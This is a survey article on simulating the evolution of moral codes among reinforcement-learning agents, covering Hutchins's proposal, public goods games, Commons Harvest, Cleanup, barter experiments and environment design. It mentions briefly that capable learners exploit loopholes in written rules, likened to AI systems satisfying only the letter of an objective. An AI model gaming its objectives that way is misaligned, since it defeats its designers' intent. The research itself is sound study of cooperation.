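# Evolving moral norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning simulations

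## The research programme and the concepts it uses

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives its own rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Because the agents can help, obstruct or rob one another, researchers treat these environments as small artificial societies and study which rules of conduct become established there. In some experiments the rules arise from the agents' interactions, while in others the researcher imposes a set of rules, measures how well the society does under them, and then revises them.

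The aim is to find good rules for a society of self-interested agents by experiment as well as by argument. Moral and political philosophers have mostly had only argument. They ask what would happen if everybody lied, or if nobody paid taxes, and reason their way to an answer. In a simulation, researchers can make everybody lie and measure the harm. The simulated world is crude, and a rule that works among a few dozen simple programs may fail anywhere else. But unlike with a real country, researchers can run the simulation a thousand times, change one rule, and run it again.

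### Hutchins's proposal

DeLesley Hutchins set out the programme in a three-part essay on the forum LessWrong in December 2024. In *Morality as Cooperation Part I* he starts from a pessimistic assumption, that humans will not be able to fully control an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. He then asks whether such machines and humans could still live together in some stable arrangement. His one working example is human society, whose members have conflicting aims and get along anyway, more or less, because they enforce a shared code against free-riders. (Free-riding means enjoying what others contribute while contributing nothing.)

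The experimental design comes in the second part. Thought experiments about rules go wrong easily and invite motivated reasoning, wrote Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, while experiments on real societies are slow, expensive and in some cases potentially catastrophic. He therefore proposes a simulation with three components:

1. A world in which agents can pursue open-ended objectives, with room for trade, specialised labour, communication, dealings among many agents at once, and combat. Computer games are his model, minus the realistic physics and graphics.
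2. Agents that learn by reinforcement to maximise their own individual objectives, and that can talk, organise into groups and advertise which group they belong to.
3. Moral codes in a domain-specific language, which is a small formal language for a single purpose. The main requirement is that a program can detect when an action breaks the code, and that other agents can observe the violation.

A moral code, in this sense, is an explicit set of rules, shared by a group, that limits or requires actions without dictating each agent's strategy. Hutchins illustrates it with three agents that pursue paperclips, profit and biodiversity. They begin with three different codes: no constraints at all, consensual trade only, and nonviolence. None of these is adequate as it stands. Nonviolence, for example, still permits theft and election hacking. He therefore expects the group to add restrictions until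 it reaches a code that all can accept. There is also pressure to limit the restrictions, because a code that forbids too much stops its own adherents from getting anything done. The agents can keep their different goals as long as they agree on what nobody may do in pursuit of them.

In a real society the members would have to negotiate such a code. Hutchins thought in 2024 that negotiation of this kind was probably beyond the language models of the day, and too expensive to simulate in any case, so he proposes to assign codes by fiat. Every agent is born into a group, and everyone in the group has the same code. This also builds in a requirement he takes from Kant, that a moral rule must hold for all members alike. His estimate of language models dated quickly. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents propose amendments to their own constitution and vote yea, nay or abstain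 on each one. (A constitution here is a moral code in ordinary language, which the agents receive as instructions.)

Once the agents have their code, two processes run at different speeds. In the inner loop, the rules stay fixed while each agent learns how best to act under them for its own benefit. In the outer loop, a genetic algorithm changes the rules, which it can do because a code is symbolic text. The experimenter scores each code by its group fitness, a number computed from the outcome of the whole society. The algorithm keeps the codes with the highest fitness, then recombines and mutates them. The resulting codes are then tested in the simulation with new learners.

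The two loops work against each other, as Hutchins intends. The code evolves slowly towards whatever helps the group, while each agent quickly learns whatever helps itself, which may include exploiting other agents or a weakness in the code. Suppose a code forbids taking food from another agent's store. A capable learner might discover that it can stand in the doorway until the owner gives up and leaves, and then claim the abandoned store. The outer loop then has to find a rule against blocking doorways, after which the learners find another loophole. Hutchins sees this as the same problem AI developers face whenever they write down an objective and a clever system satisfies only the letter of it. A code's score therefore means little until the agents have had time to work on its loopholes.

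Hutchins offered a design but no results. He hopes to show that good codes are stable, so that no agent gains by abandoning them. In *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, he also proposes testing whether political structures arise by selection and whether they survive disruption from inside and outside the group. He worries most about splintering, because a subgroup whose members deal mainly with each other has little reason to cooperate with anyone else. He can easily imagine AI systems as one such subgroup and humans as another. Researchers have since run versions of the outer loop with language models. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) evolves constitutions using a single score for the society, while *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) evolves two factions' constitutions against each other.

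### Why the prisoner's dilemma is too simple

Most simulation work on cooperation has used a far smaller world. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997), two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all are better off if all cooperate than if none do, is called a social dilemma.

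In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly, so a player can respond to a defection in a later round. Hutchins grants that researchers have learned a good deal from this game. Strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, usually do well, and similar strategies arise spontaneously when researchers let programs evolve or learn.

His objections concern what the game leaves out. The payoff table is so small that agents never have to coordinate on a complex task. They meet only in pairs, so several cooperators cannot band together against a defector, which is how enforcement usually works among people. There are no groups, so there are no insiders or outsiders. The players cannot talk, although communication greatly improves cooperation. Without talk, they cannot lie or keep a promise, so honesty and trust are missing too. Finally,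 a player has only a strategy and no separate moral code, so a researcher cannot ask whether agents with different goals could live under one rule, or how an agent might obey a rule and still cheat.

The missing moral code seems the most serious of these gaps. Researchers add players, groups and messages to games but still normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Hutchins is looking for equilibria among moral codes, with each agent free to choose its own strategy within the code. This requires a world rich enough that agents following a rule still have choices to make.

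### A social dilemma with numbers

The public goods game is only slightly richer than the prisoner's dilemma, and most of Hutchins's objections apply to it too. But it has more than two players, and its arithmetic is easy to follow.

Six players hold 10 tokens each. Each player decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and shares it out equally among all six, contributors or not. A player $i$ who contributes $c_i$ tokens ends the round with

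$$10 - c_i + \frac{1.5\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_6)}{6}.$$

| Players who contribute all 10 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 15 | – | 90 |
| Five | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| One | 2.5 | 12.5 | 65 |
| None | – | 10 | 60 |

Each contributed token becomes 1.5 tokens in the pool, which is split equally among the six players, so each receives 0.25. The giver loses 0.75 and the other five gain 1.25 between them, so the group gains 0.5 tokens overall. These amounts are the same whatever the others do, so a player always ends up with 7.5 more tokens by keeping all 10 than by contributing them all. The player gets 22.5 instead of 15 if everyone else contributes everything, and 10 instead of 2.5 if nobody else contributes.

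With the same numbers, a fine of more than 0.75 tokens for each token withheld makes contributing the better choice even for a purely selfish player, provided that the fine is certain. If the players catch a free-rider only half the time, the fine has to double. Full cooperation earns the group 30 tokens a round more than no cooperation, so enforcement that costs 31 tokens a round leaves the players worse off on average than having neither cooperation nor enforcement.

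Now let the multiplier be 0.75. The pool shrinks, and if all six players contribute everything they share 45 tokens, 7.5 each, when they could have kept 10. A group that obeys the rule "contribute all you have" to the letter ends up poorer than a group with no rule. To an observer who counts only contributions, or only compliance, the two societies look identical and equally admirable. Hutchins assumes from the start that cooperation brings a net gain, and a researcher who builds a world has to check that it really does there. (In general, with $n$ players and a multiplier $m$, the game is a social dilemma when $m$ lies between 1 and $n$. Below 1, contributing wastes tokens. Above $n$, it pays the giver directly and nobody needs a rule.)

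### Markov games, policies and the two loops

A Markov game is the standard formal model of several agents acting in a shared, changing world. Researchers use it when agents can move, resources can grow back, and actions today change what is possible tomorrow, none of which happens in a public goods round. Sontuoso (2024) describes how it works in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which might record where everyone stands, how much food is left and who owns what. Every agent picks an action, and together these form the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which depends on the old state and the joint action. Each agent receives its own reward $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and the next step begins.

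Many of the social problems in these games arise because each agent has its own reward. If all agents shared one reward, they would still have to coordinate, but they would have no temptation to free-ride. Outcomes also depend on the agents' joint action, so one agent's choices can improve or worsen another's prospects. In many of these games, an agent sees only part of the state, so it may not know, for example, which agent emptied a berry patch.

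An agent's policy, $\pi_i$, is its learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. Reinforcement learning is the process of finding out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time; in symbols, the agent adjusts $\pi_i$ to raise the expected value of

$$r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Put six such learners into the public goods game, with no memory of who did what, and the outcome is easy to predict. Each agent's reward falls by 0.75 for every token it gives. Learning pushes every contribution towards zero, and the group slides from 15 tokens each to 10. In richer games prediction is much harder, partly because every agent is learning at the same time. As Shoham and Tennenholtz point out about adaptive agents generally, while one agent adjusts to those it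 has met, they are adjusting too.

In this model, a moral code is a restriction on actions. In the public goods game, for example, "contribute at least 5 tokens" is a code, and "contribute 5, then match the average of the previous round if it was higher" is one of many policies that the code permits. The designer can enforce the code by removing the forbidden actions, or by leaving them available and attaching sanctions. A sanction is an act by which one agent penalises another for disapproved behaviour or rewards it for approved behaviour. Only the second method allows crime, so only that method can be used to study how agents respond to the prospect of punishment.

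With this notation the two loops take a compact form. For a given code $c$, the inner loop lets every agent improve its own policy until behaviour settles. The outer loop looks for the code that maximises

$$F(c) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{group outcome} \mid \text{agents have learned under } c\,].$$

Let the group outcome be the total number of tokens. An empty code scores 60. "Contribute everything", with enforcement that works, scores 90 minus the tokens spent on enforcement, and the search keeps it. In the world with the 0.75 multiplier, the same code scores at most 45, and the search discards it. The search has no information about which code is the generous one. Which codes it keeps depends on $F$, which the experimenter chooses.

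The formula also shows why the method needs so much computation. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many runs, because chance affects each one, and every run includes training an entire society. A search with 50 codes per generation, 100 generations and 5 runs per code would train 25,000 societies.

### What counts as a norm

"Norm" is a looser term than "moral code". Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014), in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, collect definitions from several fields and find little agreement. In logic, a norm is an obligation or a permission. In legal theory, it is a rule that an authority imposes and backs with sanctions, and in game theory it may be just the behaviour that most of a group has adopted. Sontuoso, following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, holds that people conform to social norms because they expect others to conform and because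 they think others believe they ought to. Here, "norm" means a shared standard of behaviour in a group, upheld by members' approval and disapproval or by expectation.

In a simulation, counting behaviour is much easier than detecting approval. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), a paper on multi-agent systems, notes that researchers commonly declare that a norm has emerged once a fixed percentage of agents follows it. By that test, six agents who have all learned to contribute nothing have a norm of free-riding. They may have one, but the count can't distinguish a standard from a shared habit. Better evidence would be agents giving up some reward to punish those who deviate, or changing their behaviour when they expect disapproval.

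Mahmoud and colleagues also relay a distinction between conventions and essential norms. A convention, such as driving on the right, involves no conflict between individual and group interests; once most drivers keep right, each driver wants to do the same. An essential norm, such as not dropping litter, asks individuals to bear a burden for everyone's benefit. Contributing to the public pool is an essential norm, so it needs enforcement, whereas a traffic convention largely does not. Successful experiments with conventions therefore provide little evidence about whether agents will learn to make sacrifices.

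### Where the programme comes from

The political scientist Robert Axelrod became known for his work on the two-person iterated prisoner's dilemma, but Axelrod (2006), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, recalls knowing that two-person encounters left out part of how people interact. In his 1986 norms game, many players watch each other. A player may defect, which benefits that player and hurts the others. Those who notice may punish the defector, though this lowers their own payoff, and successful strategies spread through the population. When later researchers re-ran the model, its norms proved fragile. Around the same time as Axelrod's followers, computer scientists came to norms through a practical problem. Stanford planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department, and the robots needed a way to avoid collisions.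 Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that the designers set a few laws in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path, and leave each programmer free within them.

Their analysis of robots on a square grid shows how much depends on that freedom. One law prevents every collision by making all the robots follow a single snaking circuit through all the cells, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may have to travel 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it. A more permissive law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, sets up one-way lanes with priority rules at the junctions. It also prevents all collisions, and it lets the robots plan near-optimal routes as long as there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz accordingly call a law useful if it leaves every agent some legal plan for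 getting between any two of the states that matter, whatever the other agents do. The agents in their model obey the law, unlike Hutchins's agents, which look for ways round it.

In 1995 Shoham and Tennenholtz worked on what researchers now call norm synthesis, in which a designer or a program computes explicit rules for a group. Two years later they turned to norm emergence, in which agents come to share a norm by interacting, without anyone writing it. They reasoned that designers cannot settle every rule in advance because they may not know the society well enough, the society may change, and the computation may be too hard. They let agents meet at random and had each one adopt whichever strategy had brought it the highest cumulative reward so far. For one class of games, they proved that choosing strategies this way eventually leads the whole population to a convention that is rational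 for its members.

Their worry about computation was well founded. The 1995 paper proves that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves the same for the related task of constructing a norm from labelled records of behaviour. These results still apply to genetic algorithms, which may find a good law but are not guaranteed to find the right one.

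Some systems combine emergence and synthesis. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, ordinary agents request rule changes and special synthesizer agents draft them. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) simulates road traffic. Its program monitors cars at a junction, and when two collide it lists the possible rules for that situation: no restriction, give way to the left, give way to the right, or always give way. It assigns each rule to a share of the cars and tracks the results. A car that drives on while the other stops gets a payoff of 1, a car that stops gets 0.7, and cars that collide get 0. Rules with above-average payoffs then spread to more cars.

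A program writes these rules, but they last only if the individual cars that follow them do well. The program stops once the mix of rules has settled. When a large majority of cars has the same set of rules, no car gains by switching to another. Hutchins would instead score a code by its effect on the whole group, so the search could select a code that every member would still profit from breaking. In the public goods game, for example, "contribute everything" earns the group 30 extra tokens, but a member who ignores it without penalty gains 7.5.

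## Building a world with scarce resources, trade and communication

Agents in the public goods game cannot steal, trade or lie, so a moral code for it can only be about contributing. Hutchins's programme needs a richer world, and its designer has to decide how scarce the resources are and how they grow back, whether agents gain by specialising, what they can see, how they can harm one another, and whether they belong to groups. Several of these settings can by themselves determine whether the agents fight, trade or ignore each other.

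### When scarcity leads to conflict

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes Gathering, a game in which two agents on a grid collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so removing the other agent benefits the shooter only by leaving it alone with the apples.

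The researchers varied both delays and trained agents for 40 million steps at each setting. The agents learned to shoot often when apples came back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. When apples were most abundant, even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to attack, because the apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them. A rule against shooting would make no difference there. Scarcity alone is not enough either, because if the apples never grew back, a rule could change who got them but not how many there were.

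Leibo and colleagues call a game like Gathering a sequential social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. Here it is a property of a whole policy, such as rarely using the beam over a thousand steps. The researchers therefore sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other, and record four average payoffs: $R$ when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $S$ for a cooperator who meets a defector, and $T$ for that defector. The game is a social dilemma if

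$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if, in addition, either $T > R$ (greed: exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it) or $P > S$ (fear: defecting is safer against a defector).

The payoffs don't show how hard each policy is to learn, which also affects how agents behave. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet with larger neural networks, the agents in Gathering became more aggressive, while the wolves hunted together more. In each game the agents shifted toward the policy that is harder to learn, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. An experimenter who used only one of these games could easily draw the wrong general conclusion about how more capable agents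 affect a society.

### Commons Harvest and Cleanup

Two games with more players have become standard. Commons Harvest goes back to Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Twelve agents collect apples, again worth 1 point each. An empty spot can grow a new apple, with a chance that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

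| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

Once an area runs out of apples, none grow back there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent that takes the last apple gets a point immediately, but if it leaves the apple, another agent may take it.

A lone agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam that removes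 its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents on the map at any one time, the apples could grow back.

The agents' fighting over apples happened to protect the apples, but the agents had not learned a norm of restraint. An experimenter who looked only at the harvest would conclude that they had learned conservation. Perolat and colleagues also found more inequality on maps with walled areas that had a single entrance than on open maps, because the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time.

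The other standard game is Cleanup, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, played with five agents. Its apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river some distance away. Each round of work and harvest goes like this:

1. Waste collects in the river, on average one new square every two steps, until it covers 40% of the water.
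2. As the waste builds up, apples grow more slowly, and near the 40% limit they stop growing altogether. The game starts in this state.
3. An agent can walk to the river and clear waste with a cleaning beam. This earns it nothing, and it can't pick apples in the meantime.
4. Once the river is cleaner, apples grow in the field, and any agent may eat them, including those that never clean.

In Cleanup, agents can eat only if someone cleans the river, but each does better by staying in the field while others clean. The game is therefore a public goods game, and it calls for an obligation, such as taking turns at the river. Commons Harvest calls for a prohibition, which is easier to police because taking an apple happens at a definite moment, whereas failing to clean does not.

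Hughes and colleagues also changed how agents can harm each other. In both of their games, firing the beam takes 1 point from the shooter, and a hit takes 50 from the target. The target stays in the game, whereas the earlier beam took harvesters out of the field. This seems clearly better for studying sanctions. The drawback is that each hit cancels the value of 50 apples, and in some of their Harvest groups the fines cancelled a large part of the gains from cooperation.

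HarvestPatch, a later variant that appears in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), makes wrongdoing still easier to detect. Apples grow in separate patches, and a patch permanently stops producing apples when an agent takes its last one. A program can check the rule "never take the last apple in a patch" from a single step of the record.

Agents that cannot tell each other apart cannot develop reputations, grudges or gossip, whatever learning algorithm they use. In Perolat and colleagues' game, each agent sees itself in blue and all the others in red. It may see that another agent emptied a patch, but it cannot recognise that agent later.

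### The Melting Pot suite and its successors

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind collected games of this kind in a suite called Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) separates the physical world, or substrate, from the agents in it. The substrate includes the map, the objects and the rules of movement. Most substrates have around eight players, but the number ranges from two to sixteen. The suite tests trained agents with partners they have not encountered before. The second version has 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023).

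Researchers still use the suite. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on six of its games, including Cleanup with seven players. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024), language-model agents play Commons Harvest. To achieve the best outcome for the group, they must spare the last apples and attack anyone who does not.

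Melting Pot's main drawback is speed. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) say in *SocialJax* that training in it requires over 1,000 processors, unless the researcher is willing to wait. They rebuilt nine environments, most of them derived from Melting Pot, to run on graphics chips. Training was at least 50 times faster on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics chip. This speedup could make a search over moral codes feasible. If training one society took a day, training the 25,000 societies of the earlier example one after another would take 68 years, or 500 days at 50 times the speed.

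SocialJax also records behaviour that may not be apparent from rewards, such as the number of river squares cleaned or apples left standing. Some of its other games would make useful parts for a larger world. In Coop Mining, an agent can dig up iron alone but needs partners for the more valuable gold. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when one agent gives them to another.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, object that sequential social dilemmas lack an ethical dimension. These games measure only whether agents cooperate for a better outcome, while in real societies an action can be wrong regardless of its outcome. In their own game, two agents find garbage in the street, and a norm forbids throwing it at the other agent. The objection is fair, but a designer can partly address it by adding trade,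 which gives agents several more ways to wrong each other.

### Barter with a built-in exchange

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) introduces a world called Fruit Market, where ten agents grow, trade and eat apples and bananas. Half are Apple Farmers and half are Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer always succeeds in harvesting a ripe apple tree, but has only a 5% chance per step of harvesting a ripe banana tree. It gets 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The reverse is true for Banana Farmers, so every agent does best by growing one fruit and eating the other.

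To trade, an agent chooses one of 18 offers, such as "1 apple for 2 bananas", which other agents can see from up to four squares away. When two agents within that distance have compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit in a single step. If several partners are available, more generous offers take priority.

The agents learned to specialise, trade and eat the fruit they liked. When apple and banana trees were equally common, they settled on trading three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they traded three apples for two bananas. The researchers had not programmed prices to follow scarcity, and both sides would have done better at any of the available prices than by eating what they grew. On some maps where the two fruits grew in different regions, a few agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive.

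The agents needed a good deal of help to learn to trade. Besides the roles, the list of offers and the automatic swap, the designers had to add a hunger penalty. An agent that has not eaten for 30 steps loses a point on every further step. Trained agents almost never went hungry, yet when Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty, virtually no trade emerged. Without it, the agents ate whatever they picked straight away and spent much of their time slowly harvesting their favourite fruit, so they rarely had any spare food to try trading. The penalty gave them a reason to carry extra food, which allowed them to discover trade by accident.

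Trade also depended on how agents could exchange fruit and which algorithm they learned with. When the program swapped fruit only for exactly matching offers, agents traded little or nothing in 4 of 14 settings. When agents could only drop fruit or hand it over, they tried this briefly and then stopped. An older learning algorithm never produced trade in the full game, and half of its agents never learned to feed themselves. A simulated society may therefore lack trade because its agents never discovered it, even though trading would have made them all better off.

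The automatic swap has a more serious drawback for the study of norms, because it makes theft and fraud impossible. No agent can take the bananas and keep its apples, so a rule about honest dealing would have no effect. The AI Economist, a simulated economy for designing taxes, automates trade further with a global market that, according to Johanson and colleagues, matches buyers and sellers anywhere on the map.

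### Exchange and tolerated theft without a protocol

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) removed the built-in exchange, and the agents still traded. Four agents gather fruits and greens in the corners of a grid. They can only move, wait, pick up food or put down half a unit of it. At each step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it carries and gets 1 point if it eats both foods but only 0.1 if it eats one. For an agent carrying only one food, half a unit of the other lasts five steps and raises its total reward over those steps from 0.5 to 5.

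The important addition is a campfire. At night an agent in the dark loses up to 10 points a step, so everyone gathers in the small lit area at the centre, with nothing to do for much of the night. For about 45,000 training iterations the agents sat by the fire and ate their own food, and then they began to swap it. Two agents stand one cell apart, each puts down half a unit of food, and they change places to collect what the other left. In four of five runs the agents formed two pairs and exchanged about nine units of each food over three nights.

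Garbus and Pollack suspected that agents keep their distance instead of meeting on one cell because this protects them against cheating, since an agent can take back its food if the partner offers nothing. To test this, they took control of agents and tried to cheat their partners, but failed every time. Stealing from outside the pair was easier, and they robbed seven of the eight pairs at least once.

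In the fifth run, two agents shared a patch of fruit and a third had a patch of greens to itself. At night, the agent with the greens put some down for one of the fruit gatherers, then traded with the other. When the researchers prevented this gift, the agent that normally received it stepped between the traders and got in their way. The researchers compare the gift to tolerated theft, a term from food-sharing research for letting others take food that is not worth defending, but it looks at least as much like extortion. The same pattern appeared in 3 of 10 further runs with unequal amounts of the two foods. In the other runs, agents traded at close to one for one even though one food was 1.5 times as plentiful as the other, so prices did not follow scarcity as they had in Fruit Market.

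Here too the designers did much by hand. They set the night penalty, placed the fire, cleared away leftover food each morning and gave agents a bonus for fresh food. With a penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out to gather both foods for themselves and traded less. With no penalty, some agents gave away food they would never eat, but reciprocal trade did not develop even after ten days of computing.

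It is also doubtful whether these agents had a norm of fair exchange. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some agents traded almost as much with a stranger, but many traded nothing. Those agents had learned a routine with one partner. The experiment does show that honest trade can arise when cheating is possible, as it must be for a norm of honesty to exist.

### Signals, fixed messages and natural language

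How agents communicate determines which kinds of honesty an experimenter can study. The simplest channel is a free signal, such as a number from 1 to 10 that nearby agents can see and that initially has no meaning. This suits research on how signals acquire meaning, but it makes lies hard to study. An experimenter would first have to show that "7" usually goes with a ripe patch, and then find an agent that sends "7" to lure others away. If agents do this often, the others learn to ignore the signal, and it loses its meaning.

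With fixed messages, the designer lists the messages and defines what each one means. The offers in Fruit Market are of this type, but they are binding because an agent can only offer fruit it is carrying and the program completes the deal. To study promises, the designer has to leave the sender free to break them. "I will clean the river for the next 50 steps" is then a promise that a program can check against the record. "Agent 4 took the last apple in patch 2" is gossip, and it may be false. The drawback of fixed messages is that agents can't negotiate about anything the designer did not think of.

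Natural language removes that limit, and agents can even bargain over the rules, as the voting agents in *Internal vs. External* do. But a program can't always detect whether "I'll try to help tomorrow" was a promise. As Garbus and Pollack point out, training on human text also shapes what language models do, which limits their use for studying how a behaviour first arises. If they keep their promises, the reason may be their training data rather than anything in the simulated world.

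| | Free signals | Fixed messages | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | Only once a signal has a stable meaning | Easy to check by program | Possible, but often vague |
| Lies | Hard to tell from noise | Compare the message with the record | Possible, including half-truths |
| Gossip | Needs signals that stand for individuals | Needs a message for reporting others | Possible |
| Negotiation | Very limited | Over listed terms | Over anything, including the rules |

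Johanson and colleagues imagine 100 very capable agents with fluent language in a realistic three-dimensional world, and doubt that they would invent much unless that world gave them an incentive to.

### A minimal world and the checks to run on it

A world that gives norms something to do can still be small. One workable specification, pieced together from these games, would be:

1. Twelve agents, each recognisable to the others, in two groups of six with visible badges. The games above have no such groups, so this part is new.
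2. Two foods that grow in patches. A patch regrows faster the more food is left in it and dies when an agent takes the last piece. Eating both foods together pays much more than eating one.
3. Agents in each group that are good at harvesting one food and poor at the other, so that they gain by trading.
4. A river that all the patches depend on and that somebody has to clean.
5. Actions for putting down and picking up food, with no automatic swap, and a place where agents have a reason to spend time together.
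6. A beam that fines its target at a cost to the user.
7. A short list of messages for offers, promises and reports, none of them binding.

Fixed messages seem best for a first version because a program can check every one. Checking them requires a full record of states, actions and messages.

Before adding any norm, the experimenter should train a single agent in this world. If it destroys its own food supply, the problem lies in the learning algorithm or the settings, and a social rule won't fix it. The experimenter should then train a full group of selfish learners over several runs, and the group should do badly. Training length matters a great deal, since the society in Commons Harvest was healthy after 500 episodes but ruined after 1,100. Repeating the runs without the beam is also worthwhile, because it shows whether fighting or fining affects the harvest before there is any rule to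 enforce.

The experimenter must then confirm that a better outcome is within reach. Hughes and colleagues did this by force. In Harvest they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. They then plotted what a cooperator and a defector earn for each number of other cooperators, in what is known as a Schelling diagram. For the public goods game with six players, no experiment is necessary. If $k$ others contribute everything, a player earns

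$$2.5\,(k+1) \ \text{by contributing}, \qquad 10 + 2.5\,k \ \text{by keeping its tokens}.$$

On the diagram these are two parallel lines, with the free-rider's always higher. In a new world the lines may cross, but defecting should earn a higher reward than cooperating at some point on the diagram, and agents should do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect. If the world has several kinds of wrongdoing, each needs its own diagram.

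Trade and communication need separate tests. Hand-written agents that swap food should earn more reward than agents that cannot trade. If they do and the learners still don't trade, the learners have failed to discover a profitable strategy. The experimenter can also take control of an agent, as Garbus and Pollack did, and try to steal, break a promise and send a false report. If the environment makes any of these impossible, the experimenter cannot test a rule against it. Randomly shuffling the messages shows whether trained agents respond to message content.

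Finally, agents must be able to obey the rule being tested. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues formally require that at least one combination of policies comply with the norms in every state. In this world, "never take the last piece of food in a patch" could fail in practice if every patch were down to its last piece and hungry agents had nothing else to eat. A few runs with agents hand-coded to follow the rule from the start will show whether this happens, before anyone spends weeks training learners.

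## Choosing the agents and the rewards they learn from

Once the simulated world works, the experimenter has to choose how its agents learn and what earns them reward. Almost any moral code will look good if the agents' rewards already include the group's welfare, and language-model agents already have norms from their training data.

### How independent learners learn

The inner loop usually uses independent learners, each of which adjusts its policy using only its own observations and rewards. An independent learner treats every other agent as part of the environment (*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, 2021), so it learns about a thief the same way it learns how fast apples grow back.

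One simple method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. This number is its estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

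The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses this rule with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent ignores earlier rounds and has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting, both starting at 0. It defects against a cooperator, and its estimate for defecting rises to 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. Next it cooperates with a cooperator, and its estimate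 for cooperating rises to 0.01 × (3 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 0.03. The estimate for defecting is higher, so the agent defects more often. If the partner keeps cooperating, that estimate rises towards 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.

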